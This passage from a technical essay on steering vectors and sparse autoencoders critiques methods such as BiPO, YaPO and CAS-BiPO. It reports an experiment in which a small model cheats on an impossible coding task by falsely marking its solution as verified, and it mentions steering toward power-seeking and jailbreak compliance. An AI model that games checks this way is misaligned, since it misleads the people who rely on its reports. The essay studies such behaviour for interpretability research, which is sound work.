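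If the axis combines two separate features and lying brings a sly tone with it, that tone will appear at −2, but the tone need not change in any particular way at +2. If there is a single underlying axis, the side effects at the two ends should roughly mirror each other. Comparing the side effects of each sign would therefore help tell the two cases apart, as would steering with each feature separately.

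A mixture of features can be useful. People who ask for an honesty axis may want both more truth and fewer lies, and Kuli's speech model could not sound angry without some of what several emotions share. But because a mixture can also work at both signs, success at both is weak evidence that an axis captures a single concept.

Conversely, a feature can appear to track one concept but have an effect that doesn't reverse. The 2026 post *Emotion steering moves cheat* gives an example, though it is a weak source. It describes one person's experiments on one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it under the site's rule against text written or edited with AI. The model was on its last attempt at an impossible programming task and faced replacement if it failed. It could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified, and did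 so in 26% of unsteered runs.

A classifier picked out an SAE feature associated with cheating. Setting the feature to zero raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, and so did forcing it to a high value. If the feature controlled cheating, one of these changes should have lowered the rate, so testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the feature. The odd part of the effect is about zero and the even part about 25 points. The author's explanation is that any crude intervention on the feature disrupts the model's deliberation. This seems plausible, although the author considers differences below about 20 points in a single setting uncertain, and two language-model judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating.

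The post also includes a steering vector that shows why a test of reversal needs a score without steering. The vector is a difference of means between stories about authorized and unauthorized actions. In one setting, the model cheated 34% of the time with the vector subtracted, 66% with it added, and 76% without steering. The post reports a swing of 32 points, but both signs reduced cheating. The swing reflects only the odd part of the effect, which is 16 points in each direction, and omits the even part, which is the average change of −26 points across both signs.

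That vector came from the third set of stories the author tried. It had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the vector from the first set, and both changed the cheating rate. The vector from the second set was slightly closer to the first, at 0.67, but had almost no effect on the cheating rate. Cosine similarity is therefore an unreliable measure of stability, and retesting the behavior is safer.

### Why sparse autoencoders are an awkward judge

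*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) used an SAE, a tool for finding single-concept features, to break down a difference-of-means steering vector for corrigibility, built from 340 pairs on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE's output was almost identical when it was given a vector of zeros instead. The strongest feature had a strength of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and the second strongest had 36.3 and 35.9.

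An SAE computes its feature strengths from an activation $h$ roughly as

$$f(h) = \max(0,\; Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training. Activations in a language model contain a large default component that is present whatever the text says. The SAE learns a bias $b$ that offsets this component, so that most features stay near zero on ordinary text. A contrastive pair has the same default component on both sides, and subtraction removes it. The bias then has nothing to offset, and it fills the readout with features that have no connection to the behavior.

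Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the bias has more influence. Lengthening the vector doesn't fix the readout, because it can't restore the default component, which the subtraction canceled as intended. A BiPO vector probably has the same problem, since it starts at zero and nothing in its training would supply that component.

Negative values are also a problem, because the SAE can't output them. Among the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should lower about half of the relevant features. The SAE lists these as zero. It can also report the wrong feature. Mayne and colleagues found that feature 14004 was active on negative prompts but not on positive ones, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either, but its direction is nearly opposite to that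 of 14004 (cosine −0.82). The SAE therefore registers a move away from 14004 as a move toward 3517, and someone reading the output would connect corrigibility with a feature that has little to do with it.

The 51.2% figure can't establish whether the corrigibility vector is a single two-ended axis or a difference of many features. An SAE with nonnegative strengths has to represent even a true two-ended axis as two features, one for each end. A vector along that axis would raise one and lower the other, just as a mixture of separate concepts would.

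One response is to let features take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the strengths with the largest absolute size, so a single feature can represent two opposite concepts. On four language models, it did better than two standard kinds of SAE at probing and steering tasks. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) retested the idea on the small language model Pythia-160M and on a vision model, and found that it reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard version, perhaps because of differences in training. Signed features could also put two unrelated concepts on one dimension, as in the French-and-dogs example.

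Mayne and colleagues propose the simpler fix of running the SAE on each prompt's activation and then subtracting the feature strengths. This way, the SAE processes only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure a vector's effect on generated text instead of decomposing the vector. They generate text with and without steering, feed both sets back through the model, and take the difference in average feature strengths between them. This works for a vector from any method.

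It also shows that a feature can represent one thing when read and produce another when used for steering. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often follows a month. The largest change was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on about 45% of tokens. The vector is therefore not a clean way to make the model name more months.

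Chalnev and colleagues then fitted a linear map from 50,000 steering vectors to their measured effects, and used it to construct vectors that raise one chosen feature with little change to the others. On nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.360 on a score that multiplies task success by coherence. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.217, and the SAE's own feature directions averaged 0.129. The most effective direction for a concept was usually not the one the SAE had learned for it. The score doesn't count side effects directly, but the measured effects on features could be used to count them when comparing one-sided and two-sided BiPO vectors at equal strength.

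### YaPO: training in the space of features

Bounhar and colleagues argue that BiPO's vectors are *entangled*, meaning that they mix several concepts because each entry of an activation serves many purposes. YaPO keeps BiPO's random sign and preference loss but learns one number for each SAE feature. With $s$ as the SAE's feature strengths for an activation $h$, and $d$ as the sign, it replaces $h$ with

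$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\max(0,\; s + d\,v)\big) + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(s)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns feature strengths back into an activation. The second bracket restores whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that a vector of zeros leaves the model unchanged. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, although its loss still compares the steered model with the unsteered one.

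Because feature strengths can't fall below zero, flipping the vector's sign doesn't always reverse its effect. If a feature has an entry of 2 in $v$ and a strength of 3, adding the vector gives 5 and subtracting it gives 1, which is a perfect reversal. If the feature is inactive, adding gives 2 but subtracting leaves it at 0, so half of the effect is even. Most SAE features are inactive at any given token, so a YaPO vector works largely as two lists of features, with the positive entries inserted when the vector is added and the negative entries inserted when it is subtracted. This allows each pole to have its own features, as with truth and lying above.

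"Sparse" describes the SAE's activations more than it describes the learned vector. The loss has no term that limits how many entries of $v$ are nonzero, apart from AdamW's mild weight decay, so the trained vector may use many features. Counting them would test the claim of monosemanticity more directly than any benchmark score.

Bounhar and colleagues tested YaPO on questions about everyday customs in 15 countries and regions across five languages, with a separate vector for each. They compared it with BiPO, with the difference of means, and with sparse activation steering (SAS), which averages SAE features without training. These four methods cover every combination of dense or sparse with averaged or trained. On Gemma-2-2B, for a mix of questions that name the country and questions that only imply it, the averages over the five languages work out as follows:

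| Method | Space | How the vector is made | Multiple choice | Written answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 27.0% | 4.97 |
| Difference of means | Dense | Averaged | 39.1% | 2.64 |
| SAS | SAE features | Averaged | 37.7% | 5.01 |
| BiPO | Dense | Trained under both signs | 30.4% | 5.24 |
| YaPO | SAE features | Trained under both signs | 42.6% | 5.27 |

YaPO's lead over BiPO on multiple choice is large and holds in all five languages. But the difference of means, which is as dense as BiPO, scored almost 9 points higher than BiPO, so density alone can't explain BiPO's low score. Averaged vectors built from SAE features did no better on multiple choice than dense ones.

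On written answers, the two trained methods, BiPO and YaPO, are practically tied. BiPO did better in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO did better in Arabic and Hindi. In English, YaPO scored slightly below the unsteered model. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, tested only in Arabic, BiPO scored 26.5% on multiple choice and YaPO scored 25.6%.

A difference in strength could explain much of this. Dense vectors from averaging changed multiple-choice answers a lot and ruined written ones, as a strong push would, while BiPO's small gains and intact prose suggest a weak push. The optimizer may be keeping BiPO's vector small. AdamW moves each entry by at most about the learning rate per update, which Bounhar and colleagues list as 0.0005, so 600 updates can move an entry by about 0.3. BiPO's vector has 2,304 entries on this model, which limits its length to about 14. Activations at a nearby layer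 have a length of about 400, according to *Emotion steering moves cheat*. YaPO's vector has some 65,000 entries, so it can grow about five times as long at the same step size if the feature directions don't systematically cancel or reinforce one another.

The same calculation casts doubt on the evidence from training speed. YaPO's loss dropped below 0.1 within 150 updates, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to cleaner gradients in a disentangled space, but YaPO can also take longer steps with its 28 times as many parameters, which would also make it learn faster. Training BiPO with a higher learning rate, or comparing the finished vectors at equal strength, would help separate the two explanations.

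The evidence on side effects doesn't favor YaPO either. MMLU accuracy, averaged by language, was 57.6% without steering, 57.5–57.6% with BiPO and 57.1–57.3% with YaPO. These differences are tiny, and a weaker vector would change accuracy less anyway. A better test of entanglement would use the Moroccan vector on Egyptian questions, because Bounhar and colleagues say dense vectors are bad at separating neighboring cultures that share a language. In their main results, they instead test each country's vector on that country's own questions.

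### CAS-BiPO: a mask over dimensions

Doan and colleagues make BiPO sparse in another way. CAS-BiPO learns a direction $v$ together with a mask $m$ that has one entry between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the activation. The steering vector is their product, entry by entry:

$$\delta = \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

After training, mask entries above a threshold become 1 and the others 0. The idea is that only some dimensions carry the behavior to the output, and that changing the rest causes side effects.

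The masked vectors steered almost as strongly as dense BiPO vectors. With a coefficient of +2, they scored 2.86–2.87 for power-seeking, compared with 2.94 for BiPO, and 3.73–3.77 for hallucination, compared with 3.84. Both methods scored near the maximum of 4 for wealth-seeking. With a coefficient of −2, the masked vectors lowered the wealth-seeking score to 1.12–1.14, while BiPO lowered it only to 1.40. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of spurious dimensions that interfere with suppression. The gap is large compared with the variation between seeds, but Doan and colleagues don't match the vectors' effects at the positive end, where scores near the maximum can hide a difference in strength.

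Neither method was consistently better on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content. At +1, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with the masked vector and 82% with BiPO's. At +2, the rates were about 2% and 0%.

Doan and colleagues describe their masks as using 10–30% of the dimensions, but these figures are the targets they set. In their ablation on power-seeking, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros produced 66%, 68% and 68%, so about a third of the dimensions remained in use each time. For hallucination and jailbreaks, 43–45% remained. The printed loss suggests why the targets had so little effect. Its sparsity term is

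$$d\,\lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $d$ is the random sign, $\lambda$ is a positive weight and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries. The term penalizes a large mask when the sign is positive and *rewards* one when it is negative. Over many batches the two cancel. If the code follows the formula, sign-flipped training has canceled the pressure toward sparsity along with the shared content.

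To show that the mask finds the right dimensions, Doan and colleagues steered at layer 15 and measured the changes one layer later. A mask covering 26.7% of the dimensions accounted for 94.3% of the change. This test is close to circular, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever steering adds in those dimensions is still there at the next layer. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. A random 26.7% of the dimensions should account for about 26.7% of the change, but the paper reports 51.2%. If the masked dimensions changed 2.2 times as much as the others, as the paper's medians suggest, their share would be about 44%, not 94.3%.

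A more useful control would apply a random mask to the BiPO vector, rescale it to its original length and score the behavior. A typical vector that keeps a random third of its entries has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original and might steer nearly as well. It would also help to know whether different seeds select the same dimensions.

Even a perfect mask would not show that a vector represents a single concept, because under superposition, features don't line up with individual dimensions. Suppose honesty is the direction $(1, 1, 1, 1)/2$ and chattiness is $(1, 1, -1, -1)/2$. A vector along the honesty direction represents only honesty, even though it uses all four dimensions. Masking the last two dimensions makes it sparser, but the result, $(1, 1, 0, 0)/2$, overlaps equally with honesty and chattiness.
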